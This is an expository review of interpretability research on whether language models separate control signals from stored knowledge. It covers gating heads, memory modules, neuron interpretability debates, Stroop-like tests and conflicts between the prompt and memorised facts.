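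Mathematics fits less well with a division between knowledge and reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model produced the same reasoning as the original and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized such sums or computes them with narrowly used directions. Either way, the method sorts weights by how widely the model uses them, not by whether they control behavior or store knowledge. A rarely used control mechanism could also have low average curvature, and the edit might remove it along with the memorized text.

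### Memory tables built into the model

Designers can also give a model an explicit store. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, did this at the Chinese company DeepSeek with a module called Engram. It takes the last two or three tokens, turns them into row numbers with a fixed formula, and fetches the vectors in those rows of a large table. The same phrase always fetches the same entry e, whatever the rest of the text is about. Two learned matrices convert the entry into a key k and a value v, and the module compares the key with the residual stream h:

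α = σ(norm(h)·norm(k) / √d)

Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of components in the vector, and σ is the logistic function, so α lies between 0 and 1. Apart from a small smoothing step, the module then adds αv to the stream. If v is (3, 0), a gate of 0.9 adds (2.7, 0) and a gate of 0.1 adds (0.3, 0). When the entry conflicts with the context, the gate tends toward zero.

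This is close to a textbook example of a gate on a store, but the two are not fully separate. The key comes from the entry itself, so rewriting an entry could also change when its gate opens.

Cheng and colleagues built a model with 26.7 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in the table, and then switched the table off. Scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81–93%. The researchers caution that the results may be noisy because the model never ran without its table in training. The tests also differ in how far a score can fall. TriviaQA gives no credit for a near miss, whereas guessing on a four-option reading test such as RACE would preserve about a third of this model's score, though that is still far below 81%.

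The table does more than supply facts. A model with the table scored 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA than a model of the same size without it, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that lookup saves work in the early layers, leaving more layers for other processing. An ordinary model can take six layers to go from reading "Wales" as a country to recognizing "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a person. With the table, activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

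A model may not use a store that is built into it. Zhao and Jones added a memory that updates as the model reads. It is meant to hold details of the current text, while the ordinary weights hold lasting facts. A learned gate mixes the memory's output with a value computed directly. In models whose attention could reach the whole text, training pushed the gates toward zero, and the memory went largely unused. The gates opened more when the researchers restricted attention to the most recent 512 tokens for most of training.

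### Four senses of separation

Engram keeps its table in its own weights, which is the most literal kind of separation from the rest of the model. Control and content are separate by component if some heads, neurons or layers do the selecting and others do the storing. They are separate by direction if they vary along different directions in activation space, whichever components write them. A model can have either kind of separation without the other. If a control head adds (2, 0) to the stream and a fact neuron adds (1, 0), the components are distinct, but a later layer receives only the sum, (3, 0), from which the two contributions can't be recovered. If a single head writes (2, 1), with control along the first coordinate and content along the second, ablating the head removes both, but ablating one direction would leave the other intact.

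Separation by causal effect requires that an intervention can change which computation governs the output while leaving the model's recall intact, or the reverse. Putting control and content in perpendicular directions does not guarantee this, because a strong push on control can weaken recall through rescaling alone. Before each block, a transformer rescales the stream to a standard size, which for this purpose amounts to dividing the vector by its length. If the stream is (3, 4), with control in the first coordinate and content in the second, its length is 5 and the next block receives a content signal of 4/5 = 0.80. Steering the control coordinate from 3 to 12 increases the length to about 12.65, so the content signal falls to 0.32 even though the content coordinate is still 4.

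Separation by training holds if further training can change how a model selects its behavior without changing what it can recall, or the reverse. It can fail even where steering works perfectly, because training changes the weights, whereas steering changes only the activations during one run. Suppose a neuron computes w·h, where the first coordinate of h carries control and the second carries content. With w = (1, 0), the neuron responds only to the first coordinate. A training example activates both coordinates, h = (1, 1), and the training step has to strengthen the neuron's response. The gradient of w·h with respect to w is h, so the step raises both weights equally, for example to (1.5, 0.5). The neuron now responds to content even when the control signal is absent.

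There is less evidence about trained models for this sense than for the others. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They found that finetuning reused functions the neurons had already acquired, and that most methods for making a model forget hazardous material appeared to hide it instead. Training can therefore change access to content without removing it. But if new behavior relies on old neurons, later changes to either may disturb the other.

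### Why one dissociation can mislead

Experiments test causal separation more directly than the other senses. The usual standard is a double dissociation, which here means two interventions that each change a different function and leave the other intact. For example, a model might be asked for a country's capital or its currency. If it answers "Tokyo" when asked for Japan's currency, it has given a true fact about Japan but the wrong kind of fact, which suggests a failure of selection. An answer of "won" names a currency, but not Japan's, which suggests a failure of recall. The numbers below are invented, for a model that scores 96% on both measures before either intervention.

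| Intervention (invented scores) | Gives the kind of fact requested | Gives a true fact about the country |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the suspected control signal | 45% | 94% |
| Ablate the suspected content store | 95% | 40% |

The bottom row alone, where recall collapses and selection survives, wouldn't show that the two functions use different neurons. Both might depend on the same pool, with recall needing 90% of it and selection only 50%. Removing any 30% of the neurons would then ruin recall and spare selection, simply because recall is more fragile. A shared pool can't explain the top row, where selection fails and recall survives, because damage severe enough to ruin selection would ruin recall first.

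Both rows together are evidence of causal separation, but they leave open whether the components are separate. David Plaut argued in 1995 that a neural network can show a double dissociation without having a separate module for each function, because different parts of one system can matter more for some tasks than for others.

The curvature edit produced a single dissociation, nearly eliminating recitation while leaving logic intact, but recitation is unusually fragile. If an edit lowers the chance of getting each token right from 100% to 95%, a model will complete a 50-token passage without error only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% of the time, while its accuracy on one-token answers will fall by five percentage points. Merullo and colleagues also used a looser score that accepts small deviations, which fell to 8.8% for passages from the training data. The looser score partly addresses this problem, but one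 wrong token changes the text the model continues from, so errors can still multiply.

Measurements taken before the edit better answer the worry about fragility. At layer 22, memorized passages activated the lowest-curvature half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. The two kinds of text therefore already used different parts of the matrix. A double dissociation would also require an edit that destroys logical reasoning but spares recitation. That may be hard with this method, because the high-curvature directions are by construction the ones that most inputs share, probably including recited passages. Switching off Engram's table is also a single dissociation, and a double one would require another intervention that disrupts reading but leaves factual recall intact.

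### Facts that select and instructions that inform

These tests require a way to decide which signals count as control. Miller and Cohen's pedestrian is a hard case because "you are in England" is a fact that also determines which way the pedestrian looks. In a language model, the same representation could supply the answer to "Which country are you in?" and then select British spelling in the next sentence.

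One way to tell the two uses apart is to hold the signal fixed and vary the other input. Let y(c, x) be the evidence for some output, given a signal c and an input x, and compare two inputs with the signal present and absent:

I = [y(c, x₁) − y(c, x₂)] − [y(0, x₁) − y(0, x₂)]

If the signal only adds a constant push toward one answer, I is zero. For the "red" color unit in the worked Stroop example, I is 0.38 − 0.10 = 0.28, because control made the unit more sensitive to the ink. "England" similarly changes how the model spells whichever word comes next. But when the question is which country the pedestrian is in, "England" pushes toward one answer regardless of the rest of the input.

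However, a nonzero I isn't enough to make something a control signal. In the miniature circuit that completes "Nobel Peace", the word "Nobel" changes the effect of "Peace", but few people would call "Nobel" a control signal. The difference seems to be breadth, since "British spelling" applies to thousands of words and "Nobel" matters in combination with only a handful. Control is therefore a matter of degree on this definition.

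A model's representation that a request is harmful counts as content when the question is whether the request could hurt someone. If the same representation also starts a refusal, it has a second use, though Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the refusal signal is at least partly distinct from it. The refusal signal is hard to classify. A weak signal leaves the reply dependent on the request, as one would expect of a gate, but a strong one produces the same sort of reply to nearly every request, so it comes close to specifying the output. Whether the signal counts as control depends on whether the outcome of interest is the choice between answering and declining or the exact words of the reply.

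The grammatical form of a prompt does not determine what its representation does inside the model. The instruction "give the capital" selects a relation and the country supplies the content, so the answer is "Paris" after "France" and "Tokyo" after "Japan". But "reply with the word Paris" is also an instruction, and it contains the whole answer. Even "give the capital" becomes content for the model to retrieve if the user then writes "repeat my first instruction".

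All of this favors treating control and content as roles that a representation plays in a particular computation. Cohen and colleagues reached a similar view of their Stroop network. Shone and Dunlap describe an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in an amount that depends on context. The vector's effect depends on the layers that read it. It may make a particular word more likely or change how a later layer responds to something else.

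The alternative, that control and content are different kinds of thing, has some support from the architecture. Engram's α is a single number between 0 and 1, so it could hold the answer to a yes-or-no question but not the name of a city. Attention weights are limited in a similar way. A component's form can thus restrict its possible roles, but most of a transformer consists of large vectors in a shared stream, which have no such restriction.

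Separation is still possible if control and content are roles that a direction plays. A direction might act as a control signal in nearly every context that matters, in which case someone could change it with little harm to recall. Showing this would take evidence from many tasks, because even a clean experiment shows only which role the direction played in the task it tested.

### Neurons with several jobs

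A more basic objection is that individual components mix functions. Early interpretability researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they called such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) state in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron's activation therefore contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context. If this is right, control and content are unlikely to be separable by component, and ablating a neuron to change control will often damage some content.

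In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% had no clear explanation. Many apparent mixtures were extensions of a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages shift with the cutoff for weak activations and with what counts as one job.

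An ablation in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports part of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized MLPs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons needed for each token was smaller in larger models, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may be easy to interpret, but the set that someone would have to understand or edit grows with model size.

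In Anthropic's reply, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron's output added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still respond to many unrelated inputs, as long as it writes one thing in response. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This suggests that a fact can be read from neurons but is spread across many of them, which fits Hase's difficulty in tying facts to layers.

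Even if MLP neurons don't use superposition, the residual stream may. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the stream, where the need for it is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Such a model would come closer to separating control from content by component than by direction. For example, if a control direction and a content direction have a dot product of 0.1, adding 5 units along the first shifts the reading of the second by 0.5. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, which is also a practical reason to work with neurons.

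None of these results sorts neurons into control and content. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplies "John" when the model names John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it names the writer of the fourth Gospel. By their measure the neuron is clean because it writes one concept, but it helps recall two unrelated facts. In a longer text, a later layer might use that "John" as a cue for which of the four Gospels to discuss. The neuron would then supply an answer in one sentence and help select one in the next, even though it writes the same concept both times.

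## Parts of trained transformers that act as gates

The "John" neuron shows how hard it can be to assign one role to a component of a large model. Roles are easier to tell apart in a model that is small enough to study completely and trained on a task that depends on selection. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (Traylor, Merullo et al., 2024) uses such a task, adapted from research on how people update working memory.

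### A small model that learned to gate

Each step of the task gives the model an instruction, a register (a named memory slot) and a symbol. The model has to answer whether the symbol matches the one the register currently holds. The new symbol then replaces the old one if the instruction is "store", while the register keeps its contents if the instruction is "ignore". In the example below, register 0 starts with D and register 1 with C.

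| Step | Instruction | Register | Symbol | Correct answer | Register 0 afterward | Register 1 afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | store | 0 | E | different | E | C |
| 2 | ignore | 1 | D | different | E | C |
| 3 | ignore | 1 | D | different | E | C |
| 4 | store | 0 | E | same | E | C |

The model's input leaves out the last two columns, so the model has to infer them from the sequence. In step 3, D has just appeared with register 1, but the answer is still "different" because the earlier instruction was to ignore it.

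The model has two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. After training on 100,000 sequences, it answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathers the instruction, register and symbol of each step into one position. The second-layer heads then read mainly from the step that last stored something in the relevant register.

Traylor and colleagues found that the keys in the QK circuit act as input gates, which determine whether an item is available for later reading. Items marked "ignore" received 0.4% of second-layer attention, while items marked "store" received 86.8%. The queries act as output gates and determine which of the available items the model reads now.

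Path patching confirmed both roles. The researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in one step and let the change reach only the second-layer keys for that step. Attention moved away from the item in every test. They then changed the register named in the current question and let that change reach only the query. Attention moved to the item in the other register, and the answer changed to match. No change to the query made the heads read an ignored item.

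Selection can't be completely separate from content, though. A model without MLPs or rescaling is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so its evidence for "same" would be the sum of one term for the current symbol and one for the stored symbol. For any two symbols A and B, the evidence for the two matching pairs (A with A, B with B) would then have the same total as the evidence for the two mismatched pairs, so it couldn't be positive for both matches and negative for both mismatches. Some attention weights must therefore depend on which symbols are present, even though the second-layer queries seem not to.

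Good performance doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to gate. When Traylor and colleagues retrained the model from 20 random starting points, five versions reached 100% accuracy and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect versions quickly passed both patching tests. Many of the others failed them, with scores as low as 49%, so they had probably learned some other strategy.

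In an extended paper under the same title, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) examined what makes gating appear. When each register had its own set of symbols and the ignored symbols came from a separate set, the model could solve the task by memorizing which symbols mattered, and it learned neither input nor output gating. When ignored symbols came from the same sets as stored ones, it learned only input gating. Gating also helped with pairings of register and symbol that the models had never seen. Models trained on the full task got 99.7% of these right, compared with 77.2% and 88.6% for models trained on the two easier versions.

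Adding a third register lowered accuracy to 95.4%, even though the model still had access to the whole sequence. The harder task was much easier to learn after training on two registers, but only if that earlier training had required gating. Soni and colleagues compare this with theories that human working memory is limited partly because it is hard to learn to manage several items.

These experiments show that ordinary attention can learn to gate without being designed to. They can't show that large language models do the same, because a large model has many more ways to solve a problem and learns from text that may rarely require this kind of bookkeeping. The small model also stores no facts about the world, so the experiments can't test whether its gates could be changed without disturbing such facts.

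### Gate heads and router heads in language models

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable division of labor in much larger models. It tested whether models can report a change that researchers make to their activations. The prompt lists ten labeled words. In some runs, the researchers add a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of the words. The model has to give that word's label, or answer "none" if it detects no change. The text is the same with or without the added vector, so the model can detect the change only from its activations.

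Three models named the right position more often than the 10% expected by chance: Qwen3-4B in 54% of test runs with an injection, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%. These figures overstate the models' general ability, because Zou and colleagues had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size gave accuracies of 0 to 7%, so the models weren't just reacting to any large disturbance.

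Zou and colleagues swapped the outputs of attention heads between runs with and without an injection to find what determined whether a model reported a change. An optimization procedure selected the 32 middle-layer heads that together were most effective at producing reports, and the 32 that were most effective at suppressing them. The two sets shared about half their heads. The paper calls these gate heads.

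Patching one head at a time revealed the router heads, which influence the reported position. Each model had only one or two of these heads, in a later layer. The table gives the main results, averaged over six ways of labeling the words.

| Measurement | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" after an injection | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to the run without one | 82% | 61% | 81% |
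| Any position named without an injection | 11% | 37% | 12% |
| The same, with gate heads set as if there were one | 42% | 69% | 63% |
| Gate heads set for position *i*, router heads for *j*: names *i* | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Gate heads set for position *i*, router heads for *j*: names *j* | 38% | 38% | 40% |

In the last two rows, which are the most informative, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. When the model named one of these two positions, it nearly always named the one where the injection for the router heads' outputs was made.

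Another experiment injected a concept at one word but forced the router heads to read from the position of a different word. Qwen then named that other word in 63% of runs, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. The share of "none" answers changed by no more than about eight percentage points, whereas resetting the gate heads had raised it by 35 to 57 points.

This is close to a double dissociation. Changing the gate heads strongly affects whether the model names a position but has little effect on which one, while redirecting the router heads does the reverse. The separation is weaker in Gemma, which still named the original word in 28% of the redirected runs. Resetting the router heads completely, instead of redirecting them, also raised "none" answers by 6 to 14 points. Zou and colleagues therefore describe the two roles as the heads' main contributions, not as completely separate functions.

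The gate heads may not be true gates. "None" is one of eleven permitted answers, so heads that only pushed for or against it could produce much of the same effect. A true gate should also change how much the router heads affect the answer. In Gemma runs without an injection, replacing the router heads' outputs with those from an injected run lowered the rate of position reports by 2 points when the gate heads were in their normal state, and raised it by 19 when they were set as if there had been an injection. In Qwen, the corresponding increases were 4 and 14 points. In Llama, both were about 6, which looks more like a constant push. The comparison is rough because the figures for unmodified runs come from only 180 prompts.

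The two roles belong to different heads, but this is weaker evidence than the effects of swapping them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five language models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits looked different but worked almost equally well on one another's inputs. The same method did detect a real difference in small models trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Distinguishing these cases requires testing what the components do, as Zou and colleagues did.

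The experiment does not show what gate heads do in ordinary use, without injected vectors. They may respond to natural inputs that affect the activations in a similar way. A head that helps trigger refusals has a comparable but partial influence. When Frank removed it, the direct contributions of five of the six later amplifier heads tested weakened but did not disappear.

### Stroop tests on AI models

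The Stroop task tests whether a model can follow an instruction when a competing response is stronger. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models a text version, with a written label in place of the ink color. The models were right 92.6% of the time when the word and label agreed, but only 55.5% of the time when they conflicted. People's accuracy on the original task fell from 97.6% to 92.5%.

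In conflicting trials, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. These answers made up about five in six of the models' errors, so most of the errors were failures of selection. Such answers show that the models processed the word, but not that the models could have used the label without it.

Interference was smaller in the nine models with at least 27 billion weights. Their accuracy fell about 4 percentage points more than people's did, compared with 32 points more for all 54 models. The uncertainty range for the smaller figure includes no difference from people, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend with size across the full set. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because the text version doesn't record the delays that conflict causes in people.

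*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports interference when a prompt gives familiar words new meanings. This happened in all 11 versions of open-weight models tested, which had up to 9 billion weights. The interference was smallest when words took on the meanings of their opposites. Average interference, measured in log-probability, was 3.15 when the new meanings appeared as the rules of a game and 1.75 when they appeared in a technical document, so the framing of an instruction affects how well it overrides a habit.

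People also show conflict adaptation, in which they handle a conflicting trial better if the previous trial conflicted too. One explanation is that conflict increases control, which is still active when the next trial begins. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) tested 13 models that accept images. Each image contained two color words in colored ink, and the model had to name both ink colors in order. When the second word conflicted with its ink, 12 models gave the correct color a higher probability if the first word had conflicted too. The exception was a model with 72 billion weights that made no errors, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

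These results could arise without a mechanism that detects conflict and increases control. Hu concedes that a conflicting first word may just help a model understand the task. If RED appears in red ink, the answer "red" is correct whether the task is reading words or naming colors. If RED appears in blue ink, the model's answer of "blue" fits only color naming, so the model can use it as an example when naming the second color.

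Hu also examined one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. One group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when a conflicting word followed another conflicting word. Setting these features to zero raised the error rate on conflicting words from 17.5% to 59.2% when they followed a matching word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% when they followed another conflicting word. The error rate on matching words hardly changed.

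One would expect this pattern if the ablation removed a control signal, but the ablation might instead have damaged color recognition and left selection intact. A model that has lost all information about ink color can still answer correctly on matching trials by reading the word. A test with colored rows of Xs could separate these explanations, because it requires color naming but involves no competing word.

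After the ablation, the model also sometimes answered "ink" instead of a color, which suggests broader damage. The features respond in many unrelated contexts and have no clear interpretation. They could still have a control function, since a general control signal would also be active in many contexts, but their broad activity makes harmful side effects from ablating them more likely.

### Gates that designers build in

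Researchers have to search for the gates described so far, but many transformers also have gates in their design. In a gated MLP, which is common in current language models, each neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

MLP(h) = W₂[σ(W_g h) ⊙ W₁h]

Here W_g is the matrix that produces the gate readings, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. If a neuron's ordinary reading is 5 and its gate value is 0.1, its activity is 0.5. This multiplication acts as a gate, but it is little evidence of control in the wider sense, because each gate affects a single neuron, both readings come from the same stream, and training does not reserve either reading for information about goals.

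Some models also gate whole attention heads. Because attention weights sum to one, an ordinary head has to read something even when nothing in the text is relevant. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes a simple remedy. Each head computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the current activation, and the model multiplies the head's output by it:

g = σ(w·h), output = g × (ordinary output)

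In the Nobel example, the head wrote (2.64, 0.12). A gate of 0.1 would reduce this to about (0.26, 0.01). The head would still read mostly from "Nobel" because the gate leaves the attention weights unchanged, as *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains for a similar design. Like the gate on Engram's table, this one is a single number and comes close to pure control over one head. But it depends on the content of h, and an edit to h could change both the gate and what the head reads.

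Mixture-of-experts models make selection more explicit. They replace an MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router resembles the railroad switch in Miller and Cohen's account of the prefrontal cortex. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that, in two open models, the features that predicted when a given expert would be active fell into about 11 separate clusters of meaning on average, so an expert did not typically correspond to a single subject such as law or chemistry. Routing also depended on many features jointly.

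*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that models route tokens with similar activations to the same experts, whether or not a person would group those tokens by subject. However, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built models from very small experts, each of which can write along only one direction, and found that interventions on individual experts had predictable effects on the output. Expert size may explain much of the difference, since a larger expert can perform many unrelated functions.

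Changing a router is a poor way to alter behavior control without affecting stored knowledge, whatever the experts specialize in. The experts are MLPs and probably hold much of the model's knowledge, so sending a token to a different expert changes which stored information the model can use, as well as how it processes the token.

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, tried a different kind of router, one that removes parts of what each head writes. Each head learns four directions d₁ to d₄, and a small network reads the whole sequence and assigns each direction a weight r between 0 and 1. The head's output o becomes

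o′ = o − Σₖ rₖ(o·dₖ)dₖ

If o is (3, 4) and the router gives the direction (1, 0) a weight of 1, the head writes (0, 4). Researchers use the same operation to ablate a direction, but here the model applies it to itself and can vary its strength.

In a model with 433 million weights, switching this router off lowered accuracy at continuing repeated sequences from 93.4% to zero and made the correct answers to eight factual prompts extremely improbable. Removing the three attention heads most involved in continuing sequences lowered accuracy only to 92.5%. Taylor concludes that the mechanism coordinating the heads is essential, while individual heads are replaceable.

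The results don't show that selection is the router's essential contribution. For the prompt "The capital of France is", turning the router off lowered the logit for "Paris" from 4.73 to −6.21, but the logit was still 4.10 when Taylor fixed every routing weight at 0.5. In this case, the high logit depended on reducing the outputs, but hardly on the router's choice of which parts to reduce.

The router's choices do matter for text in general. When Taylor replaced them with the best single fixed weight, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 15 to 3,575. But layer 9, where routing mattered most, was among the layers whose routing adapted least to the kind of text. Switching off its routing raised perplexity to 57.6, although that routing varied 127 times less between subjects than layer 0's. Switching off routing in layer 0 lowered perplexity slightly. These results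 come from one training run of one model, which had learned to rely on the router from the start.

### Do transformers lack an executive gate?

Some theorists doubt that transformers have anything like the brain's control system. In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure that links items and events in memory. In this view, attention is good at retrieving related information but has no separable equivalent of the gate in the basal ganglia. Attention weights rank sources in the same operation that retrieves from them, so no independent circuit can withhold information, release it, or adjust access according to reward. The essay is theoretical and reports no experiments.

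This is largely right as a description of the basic architecture. Soni and colleagues also found that attention doesn't provide gating automatically, since their models learned it only when the task required it. But a trained model may have a gate even if its design doesn't include one. In the introspection experiments, the heads that regulated reporting were different from the heads that supplied the position. When the gate heads were reset, the answer was still "none" in 54 to 76% of runs, even when the router heads carried information about an injection. Information can therefore be withheld by components separate from those that retrieve it.

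Seol also warns against inferring a part's function from what happens when it is removed. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed the danger in 2017 by disabling transistors in a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple II, as it ran video games. Some transistors did general work that only one of the games needed, so disabling them stopped only that game and made them look dedicated to it.

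This objection applies to Hu's ablation, which may have removed something needed for naming colors but not for reading words. It is weaker against Traylor's and Zou's patching experiments, which replaced one meaningful value with another and produced a specific new answer. Patching a part that only supported the task in a general way would be unlikely to make the model switch from one chosen position to another.

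Seol's point about reward is more convincing. In Miller and Cohen's theory, the brain keeps learning from rewards when to update its goals. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Its gates can respond to new text, but the rule for opening them doesn't change with success or failure unless someone trains the model further. The same is true of gates that designers build in.

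Seol also argues that working memory has to protect what it holds from distraction, whereas a transformer merely keeps earlier text available. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) provides evidence for this claim. It tested fifteen language models on whether each letter in a series matched the letter a fixed number of places earlier. Like people, the models often reported a match for lures, which are letters that match one at the wrong distance.

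When the models missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task were usually attending to the right position. At a distance of two, they attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses. The models also had the information needed to reject lures. A probe could separate true matches from lures almost perfectly, while the models' own answers did so only slightly better than chance.

Gong then compared two remedies, measuring performance by d′, which is zero at chance and rises as the model gets better at telling matches from non-matches. Sharpening the attention of the main heads raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Partly erasing the identities of all the earlier letters except the right one raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, with 14 billion weights, the same erasure at a distance of three raised d′ from 1.60 to 3.38. Erasure requires knowing the right letter in advance,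 so it isn't a practical fix, but it shows that the models could find the right letter and that the other letters still interfered with the answer.

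## Choosing between the prompt and stored knowledge

In Gong's memory task, all the competing letters came from the prompt. A model faces a different conflict when the prompt contradicts what training stored in its weights. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" A model that follows the prompt answers "London", and one that relies on stored knowledge answers "Paris". This is the closest analogue of the Stroop conflict in language models, because two sources supply different answers to the same question and the model can give only one. Neither source is always right. Users want the model to follow the prompt when they paste in this morning's news, but not when their search results include a hoax.

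*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts of this kind. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, but small changes in wording could matter more than size. In Qwen3-14B, the share of memorized answers differed by 95 percentage points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the share of prompt-based answers from 29% to 93%. The same filler often had the opposite effect in other model families. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between prompt and memory isn't a stable property of a model.

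A model may repeat a false claim from the prompt because it has no stored answer to compete with it. When asked who wrote a book, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights never named the right author, even without a false claim in the prompt. Capitals are a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion weights have usually stored the right answer.

### The search for memory heads and context heads

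Early studies looked for attention heads that favored one source. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) found a head in Pythia-1.4B that promoted the memorized capital of a country when the prompt stated a different one. Reversing and slightly weakening the head's output raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86%. Amplifying it raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mainly promoted words related to geography, and the intervention failed on a dataset with other kinds of facts, so the head seems to supply place names rather than control which source the model uses.

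Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that attention heads can also favor the stored answer by suppressing the one in the prompt. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", after which GPT-2 favored the true answer in only 4% of cases. The two heads that most helped the true answer attended to the false one and lowered its logit. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by five, GPT-2 favored the true answer in 50% of cases. In the France example, such heads would help "Paris" by lowering the logit of "London", without supplying "Paris".

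*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) went further and proposed that "memory heads" and "context heads" have mutually exclusive roles. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles depend on the prompt. In Gemma-2B, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt made a false claim in a single sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead. Removing more heads could also be less effective. With such paragraphs, removing the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the true answer from 3% to 24%, but removing ten raised it only to 14%.

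A fixed set of heads therefore makes a poor switch. A direction in the residual stream might work better, because different heads could write to it in different contexts.

### A single coordinate that selects the source

Minder, Du and colleagues looked for such a direction in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024). They first added an instruction to make the correct choice unambiguous. The answer to the France question is "London" when the instruction is "Only listen to the context" and "Paris" when it is "Ignore the context". The claim and the question stay the same, so the two prompts differ only in which source the model should use. The researchers scored models by pair accuracy, which gives credit only when a model answers both versions correctly, so a model that always follows the same source scores zero.

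They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, then patched the outputs of its attention blocks at the last token with activations from the other prompt in the pair. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to change the model's answer from "London" to "Paris" or the reverse. When the patch switched the model to the prompt's answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers passed on which source to use and later layers retrieved the answer.

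The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carried the choice. Let u be a vector of length one, h the activation they want to change, and h′ the activation from the other prompt in the pair. The patch is

h ← h + (u·h′ − u·h) u

This replaces the coordinate along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if the coordinate is 5 in the "London" run and −4 in the "Paris" run, patching the "London" run with the "Paris" coordinate subtracts nine units along u. Training kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u to make the patched run give the other prompt's answer as reliably as possible.

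Finally, Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and set the coordinate by hand, using 6 to make the model answer from the prompt and −6 to make it answer from memory. The same value of −6 should produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, so it can't contain the answer and fits the definition of a control signal.

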